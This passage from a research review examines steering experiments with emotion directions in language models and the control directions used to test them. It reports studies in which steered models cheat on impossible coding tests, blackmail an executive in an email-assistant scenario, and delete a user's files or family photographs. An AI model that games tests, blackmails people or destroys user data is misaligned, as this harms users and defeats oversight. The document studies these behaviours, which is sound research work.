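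Shih and colleagues give an example of stronger evidence for the second claim. They trained a model to track the state of a puzzle through a series of moves, then edited its internal record of the current state without changing the text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. Under the first set of rules, a steering vector also produced the intended next state 64% of the time. But the vector changed the activation more than twice as much as the edit did, and at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the activation that held the state.

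Researchers could test a fear direction in a similar way, using a story about a woman who hears an intruder. If steering changes how afraid the model represents her to be, the same steering should make her run when the back door is open and hide when it is locked. If it only promotes fearful words, she will tremble and scream in both versions, but whether she runs or hides will depend on the door no more than it did without steering.

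## Do changes in the model's choices survive comparison with other directions?

The strongest claims about emotion directions concern decisions. If steering toward desperation makes a model cheat more often, the direction seems to do what desperation does in people. But almost any push can tip a close decision, so researchers also need to know what other pushes do. They have used five kinds of comparison:

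| Comparison direction | Explanation it tests | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random, of equal size | Any push of this length changes the choice | Any direction built from real text changes it |
| Random, of equal impact | Any equally large disturbance of the output changes it | A meaning other than emotion changes it |
| Perpendicular to the emotion directions | Pushes outside the emotion directions change it too | Words or topics inside the emotion directions change it |
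| Another emotion | Emotion or unpleasantness in general changes it | A situation typical of this emotion changes it |
| Built from surface wording | Particular words or numbers change it | Wording that nobody thought to test changes it |

### Sixty-four activities and 35 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion directions change what Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They listed 64 activities and had the model choose between two of them, for all 4,032 ordered pairs. From the choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity. In this system, which comes from chess, a lead of D points means winning with probability

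p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion scores on the words describing it. Across activities, the "blissful" score correlated with Elo at 0.71 and the "hostile" score at −0.74. To test for a causal effect, they steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities but not the other half. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' Elo by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. If an activity had an even chance of being chosen over another whose Elo stayed the same, the first shift would raise that chance to 77% and the second would lower it to 15%. Across 35 emotion directions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well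 the emotion's score had predicted preference.

All 35 steering interventions had the same strength and acted on the same words, so general damage can't explain why bliss and hostility had opposite effects. But steering on an option's description may change how the model interprets the option. Sofroniew and colleagues checked this by asking the model to describe the activities under steering. With "blissful" at a strength of 0.3, the model still mentioned defrauding elderly people, but called it "delightful and heartwarming". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it no longer mentioned the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. With "hostile" at 0.5, it responded with insults to both the fraud and a request about explaining science.

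A model that chooses the steered fraud option may therefore no longer represent it as fraud. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that strong steering may confuse the model about its input. A change in preference at a steering strength of 0.1 would be better evidence, because at that strength the model still recognized the fraud and declined to help. Researchers could also ask the steered model whom an activity harms. A correct answer would suggest that steering had made the option more attractive without stopping the model from recognizing what it was.

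### A high correlation with the wrong sign

A correlation of 0.85 across 35 directions looks like 35 separate confirmations, but it may be closer to one. Suppose the directions share a valence component w:

vᵢ = aᵢw + eᵢ

where aᵢ is how pleasant emotion i is and eᵢ is everything specific to it. If g is the direction that makes an activity more attractive, a small push along vᵢ has an effect proportional to

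g · vᵢ = aᵢ(g · w) + g · eᵢ

When the first term dominates, the effects follow valence. How well an emotion's score predicts preference also follows valence, with a correlation of 0.76 in Claude. The two will then correlate strongly across the 35 emotions, with the same sign as g · w.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* (Hong, 2026), a post on a personal research site, followed Anthropic's recipe on Llama 3.1 8B with 205,200 stories written by Llama. The readings closely matched those from Claude, correlating with preference at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile". But the correlation between readings and steering effects was −0.962, and only 3 of 35 directions moved the average preference the expected way.

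Hong counts the size of this correlation as a successful replication but its reversed sign as a failure. The post attributes the reversal to safety training, because positive steering raised the model's preference for helpful activities but lowered its preference for unsafe ones by more. This explanation may be right, but the reversed sign still contradicts the original finding that pleasant emotions make options more attractive on average.

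The shifts were also tiny. Steering with "content" lowered the steered activities' scores by 4.6 points, and "hostile" raised them by 0.7. A loss of 4.6 points lowers an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to 49.3%. Correlation doesn't depend on the size of the effects, so it can be nearly perfect even when they are negligible. In an earlier and smaller run on the same model, Hong found a correlation of +0.868, with the expected sign for all ten directions. Because the result reversed between two versions of one researcher's procedure, it is weak evidence about Llama and even weaker evidence about Claude.

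The link between valence and preference also looks weaker in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than Sonnet 4.5. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, cites figures from the system card Anthropic published with the model. Emotion scores on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at only −0.14 to 0.22. The valence pattern in Sonnet 4.5 may depend on the model or on the list of activities.

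### How high a bar do random directions set?

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, the valence direction beat the strongest of 50 random directions of equal size only after neutral-component removal. The researchers measured M, the log-probability of the answer "positive" minus that of "negative", after steering in each direction:

response = ½ · [M(+v) − M(−v)]

Damage that shifts M by the same amount for both signs cancels out. The table shows the responses at 5% of the activation's norm, including those to a typical random direction.

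| Model and texts | Raw valence | Cleaned valence | Random, median | Random, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.101 | 0.799 | 0.042 | 0.219 |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.342 | 1.208 | 0.140 | 0.473 |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.057 | 0.187 |
| 3B, tweets | 0.276 | 1.214 | 0.136 | 0.590 |

The raw direction had about twice the effect of a typical random direction in every row, so it would have looked successful if compared with the median. The cleaned direction had 2.1 to 3.6 times the effect of the strongest random one. A direction with no special connection to sentiment has a 1 in 51 chance of beating all 50 random ones.

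Beating them is still not very hard. For small pushes, the response is proportional to the cosine between the steering direction and the direction g to which the answer is most sensitive. In d dimensions, random directions have cosines with g that are typically around 1/√d, and the largest of 50 is about 2.5 times that:

2.5/√896 ≈ 0.08 in the smaller model and 2.5/√2048 ≈ 0.06 in the larger.

Any direction whose cosine with g is above 0.08 will usually win the comparison. By the same calculation, the cleaned valence direction had a cosine of roughly 0.4 with g for film reviews in the smaller model, and the raw one had a cosine of about 0.05. The cleaned direction is clearly relevant to sentiment, but a direction for politeness or for praise of actors might also exceed 0.08.

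### Equal impact instead of equal size

A random push often changes the output less than an emotion direction of the same length because later layers ignore much of it. Ferrara therefore matched the effect on the output instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P contains the model's next-token probabilities without steering, Q those with steering, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

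The divergence is zero if steering changes nothing and ln 2 if P and Q have no tokens in common. When the steering vector is short, the divergence grows with the square of its length, so a random direction that produces a quarter of another direction's divergence at the same length must be made about twice as long to match it. For each model and dose, Ferrara rescaled three random directions until their average divergence was within 3% of the divergence produced by a pain direction from earlier research.

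The aim was to test whether models can report an injected state. If a model detects only a disturbance, it should respond the same way to a pain vector and an equally disruptive random vector. The models almost never named the pain, so there were few reports for this control to explain. Matching on disruption can require a longer random vector, which may move the activation further from natural ones. Comparing the pain vector with random vectors of equal length and with others of equal disruption would show whether the conclusion depends on how they are matched.

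### Pain, sadness and a random push

For a test of behavior, Ferrara used random directions of equal size. The model had to press one of two buttons. One supposedly relieved its pain but deleted the user's files, or in another version the user's poems and photographs of their children. The other did nothing. These are the rates of harmful choices in Qwen2.5 7B:

| Steering | Deletes files | Deletes poems and photographs |
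|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Pain | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| Sadness | 39.6% | 24.3% |
| Random | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| Fear | at most 9.9% | at most 9.9% |

The jump from 3.5% to 48.0% is not strong evidence that pain drives harmful behavior, because the random direction reproduced 72% of the increase for both buttons. That result comes from a single random direction, but in Qwen2.5 32B three random directions raised harmful choices from zero to between 11.9% and 27.5%, and sadness had a larger effect than pain.

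The order of the buttons mattered too. Under the pain direction, the 32B model deleted the photographs in 92.1% of trials when the harmful button was described first, and in 15.8% when it was described second. Without steering, it never deleted them in either order. Much of the effect was therefore a tendency to choose whichever button was described first. When the relief button harmed nobody, steering toward pain lowered the rate of pressing it from 63.9% to 33.7%, so the direction didn't make the model seek relief either.

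In another version, pressing the harmful button brought no relief, and the alternative either did nothing or turned on a desk lamp. The 32B model deleted the photographs at these rates:

| Alternative | Pain | Sadness |
|---|---|---|
| A switch that does nothing | 56.2% | 55.9% |
| A desk lamp | 80.2% | 29.2% |

Whether a direction's effect is specific can depend on the alternatives the model has. When the alternative was the lamp, the effect looks specific to pain, and pain also had a larger effect than the random direction in every model tested. When the alternative was the inert switch, pain and sadness had the same effect. An inert alternative may exaggerate harmful choices if steering makes the model prefer any button that does something. This could explain why sadness had less effect with the lamp than with the switch, but not why pain had more.

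### Blackmail, cheating and the situation

Sofroniew and colleagues used other emotions as the comparison when they tested how steering affects misbehavior. They gave the model seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating was about 5% when they steered away from "desperate" at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% when they steered toward it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% when they steered away from it to about 10% when they steered toward it. In the scenario where an email assistant can blackmail an executive, the model did so in 72% of trials when steered toward "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 and in none when steered away from it.

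Steering toward "happy" and toward "sad" both lowered the rate of blackmail. If valence alone drove the behavior, the two should have had opposite effects. Arousal alone doesn't explain the results well either, since steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail. So the pattern in stated preferences, which largely followed valence, doesn't carry over to the decision to blackmail.

The shared effect of "happy" and "sad" could come from disruption. To blackmail someone, the model has to connect several emails, identify the leverage and write a threat, and steering in many directions might interrupt that. Steering with random directions at the same strength would show how often this happens. But disruption can't explain why "desperate" made blackmail more common.

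Peiris argues that emotion directions may represent the situation a person is in rather than the emotion. People write about desperation when someone is running out of options, so a direction built from desperate characters will partly represent having few options. That part could encourage cheating without any representation of desperation. Peiris points out that the model cheated without sounding desperate when it was steered toward "desperate". It also cheated when steered away from "calm", but then it sounded frantic.

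The best evidence for this view comes from comparing emotion directions with non-emotional ones. In the Mythos Preview system card, steering toward paranoia made the model stop and think, which reduced destructive actions. Steering toward a perfectionist personality had the same effect. Peiris takes this as a sign that both directions put the model in a cautious context. But the two directions could have the same effect for different reasons, just as a frightened person and a conscientious one may both check their work. A more informative test would remove the part the two directions share and steer with what remains of each.

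Researchers can also make a situational context fit almost any result unless they define the context in advance. They could build a "few options left" direction from stories about calm people with few options, such as a chess player with one legal move or a plumber with one spare valve. If this direction increased cheating as much as the "desperate" direction did, researchers would no longer need the emotion to explain the effect.

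### Risk and the number of cards

Directions for surface wording made a large difference in a study of risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions in nine ways and tested them on four open models. Each model decided how many cards to turn over at the risk of hitting a losing one, and how far to pump up a balloon at the risk of bursting it. It also filled in two questionnaires. The table gives median effects, in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. The researchers counted effects above 3.5 as real.

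| Source of the direction | Risky choices | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | 6.2 | 6.9 or 33.4, depending on the questionnaire |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| General personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions derived from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves, but passed none of 40 tests of behavior. Emotion directions also come from descriptions of people, so a change in stated preferences may not carry over to actions. Sofroniew's team tested actions separately and found that they changed in Claude.

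The directions from the model's own choices had by far the largest effect on behavior, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other task, so they were not directions for risk-taking in general.

Only the directions derived from task instructions seemed to affect both behavior and self-report. One of these instructions began "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", which mentions quantity as well as risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve directions for task wording, quantities, answer format and agreement with questionnaire items, and removed these components from the steering directions. The instruction directions then kept 32% of their effect on behavior, while the directions derived from the model's own choices kept 74%. Removing the quantity components caused most of the loss. The instruction directions' remaining effect on behavior did not pass the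 threshold at any dose.

The lost 68% may still have had something to do with risk. In both tasks the riskier choice is also the larger number, and the researchers note that a quantity cue may be part of the intended policy. A task about how much insurance to buy would separate risk from quantity, because the cautious choice is the larger number. The coding tests need a similar control, because a direction built from phrases such as "try another approach" might increase cheating without any desperation.

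### Directions built from photographs

Extracting directions from images is another way to rule out the effects of a story's wording. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for six emotions from photographs of faces and from stories, in three models that process both text and images. They then steered at a strength of 0.5 on the part of the input that encodes a new face, and measured the probabilities of the emotion words.

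Steering Qwen3-VL with an emotion direction derived from photographs raised the log-probability of that emotion by 4.96, which multiplies its probability by about 140. The log-probabilities of the other emotions fell by 1.43 on average. Random directions of equal size and directions perpendicular to the emotion directions had almost no effect.

The perpendicular control may add little to the random one. The six emotion directions span only five dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional space, and those five contain on average 0.12% of a random direction's squared length. Removing that part leaves the random direction almost unchanged. A stricter control would start with a direction for something the model can detect, such as the difference between old and young faces, and then remove the emotional part.

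Directions from stories steered the interpretation of faces about as well as directions from photographs, although the cosine between the two kinds was only 0.15 to 0.31, meaning they shared 2% to 10% of their squared length. Steering with only the shared part would show whether it causes the effect. Quirks of the stories can't explain the effect of the photograph directions, but emotion vocabulary could, since those directions also promote emotion words and the test measures emotion words.

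Steering with anger and fear directions made the model more likely to call a face dangerous, and steering with a happiness direction made it more likely to call a face safe, although valence alone might produce the same pattern. Steering also changed the model's answer about emotion for 47% of faces, but its answer about gender for only 2%. The model may have been more certain about gender, which could explain the gap. If steering with a gender direction changed the answers about gender but not those about emotion, certainty could not explain both results.

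### Choices after identical text

In most steering experiments, the model can read what it wrote under steering. Those words may then influence its choice even if the steering has no other effect. In the blackmail scenario, for instance, frantic reasoning could lead to a frantic decision. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the influence of the model's words from any other effect of steering.

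The researchers built a valence direction from passages about four pleasant and four unpleasant states, then removed the main patterns found in neutral text. The model "visited" two zones with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, six times each, and wrote a few sentences during each visit. The researchers steered the model only during visits to one of the zones. They then turned the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

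As a model reads, it stores numbers for every token that the attention units use later. This store is the KV cache. In the stricter version of the experiment, the model wrote all its passages without steering. Berg and Kaiser then had it process the same text again, steering on one zone's passages. They compared

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

with and without that steering. The text was identical in both cases and nothing steered the model at the moment of choice, so only the cache could make a difference.

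In five of seven open models, positive steering made the zone more attractive and negative steering made it less attractive, in proportion to the steering strength. Random directions had much smaller effects. So did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. Some of these moved the choice the same way whether the steering was positive or negative, which suggests that the models were reacting to steering in general rather than to what the direction represents.

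Steering might also have made the zone's name more likely as an answer to any question. To test this, Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid. If p is the effect on preference and s the effect on saying the name, the two questions measure

continue: p + s and avoid: −p + s

and half the difference between them is p. The effect reversed in all five models that had shown it, so it wasn't just a bias toward the name. On the combined measure, valence beat the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models, although in one of the remaining two the whole effect came from the "avoid" question.

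They also checked whether steering had damaged the models' memory of the passages. The preference experiment in Claude needs a similar check. Word-for-word recall stayed accurate at all doses in most models, but it was much worse at high doses in Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B. Mistral was one of the five models with a clear effect.

The experiment gives good evidence that valence in the cache can influence a choice, but not that the model acts on a feeling of its own. Steering on passages about visits by a person named Maya moved the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much. It also changed the model's prediction for Sam, who had visited neither zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly gives the zone a value that applies to anyone. The direction could therefore represent good and bad in general, which is one of the alternatives to functional valence that Williams lists.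 Comparisons with size and speed do little to test that reading. A direction built from descriptions of well-made and badly made tools would test it better, because it involves good and bad without anyone's feelings.

The effect also depends on training. In the base version of OLMo 2 32B, steering hardly influenced the choice. Its influence grew mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, although the valence direction barely changed. A model can therefore contain a valence direction without using it for this kind of decision.

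In a last test, Berg and Kaiser gave the trained OLMo model a tool for switching off steering, without disclosing what the steering was. The model used the tool on 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under random directions. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than it did without steering.

The model might switch off negative steering to counter the internal state itself. But in this test it could also read its own steered answers, and seeing several miserable-sounding replies could be reason enough to press reset. The random directions matched the negative steering in size but not in how much they changed the text. Using random directions that change the text equally, or keeping the text identical across conditions, would help separate the two explanations.
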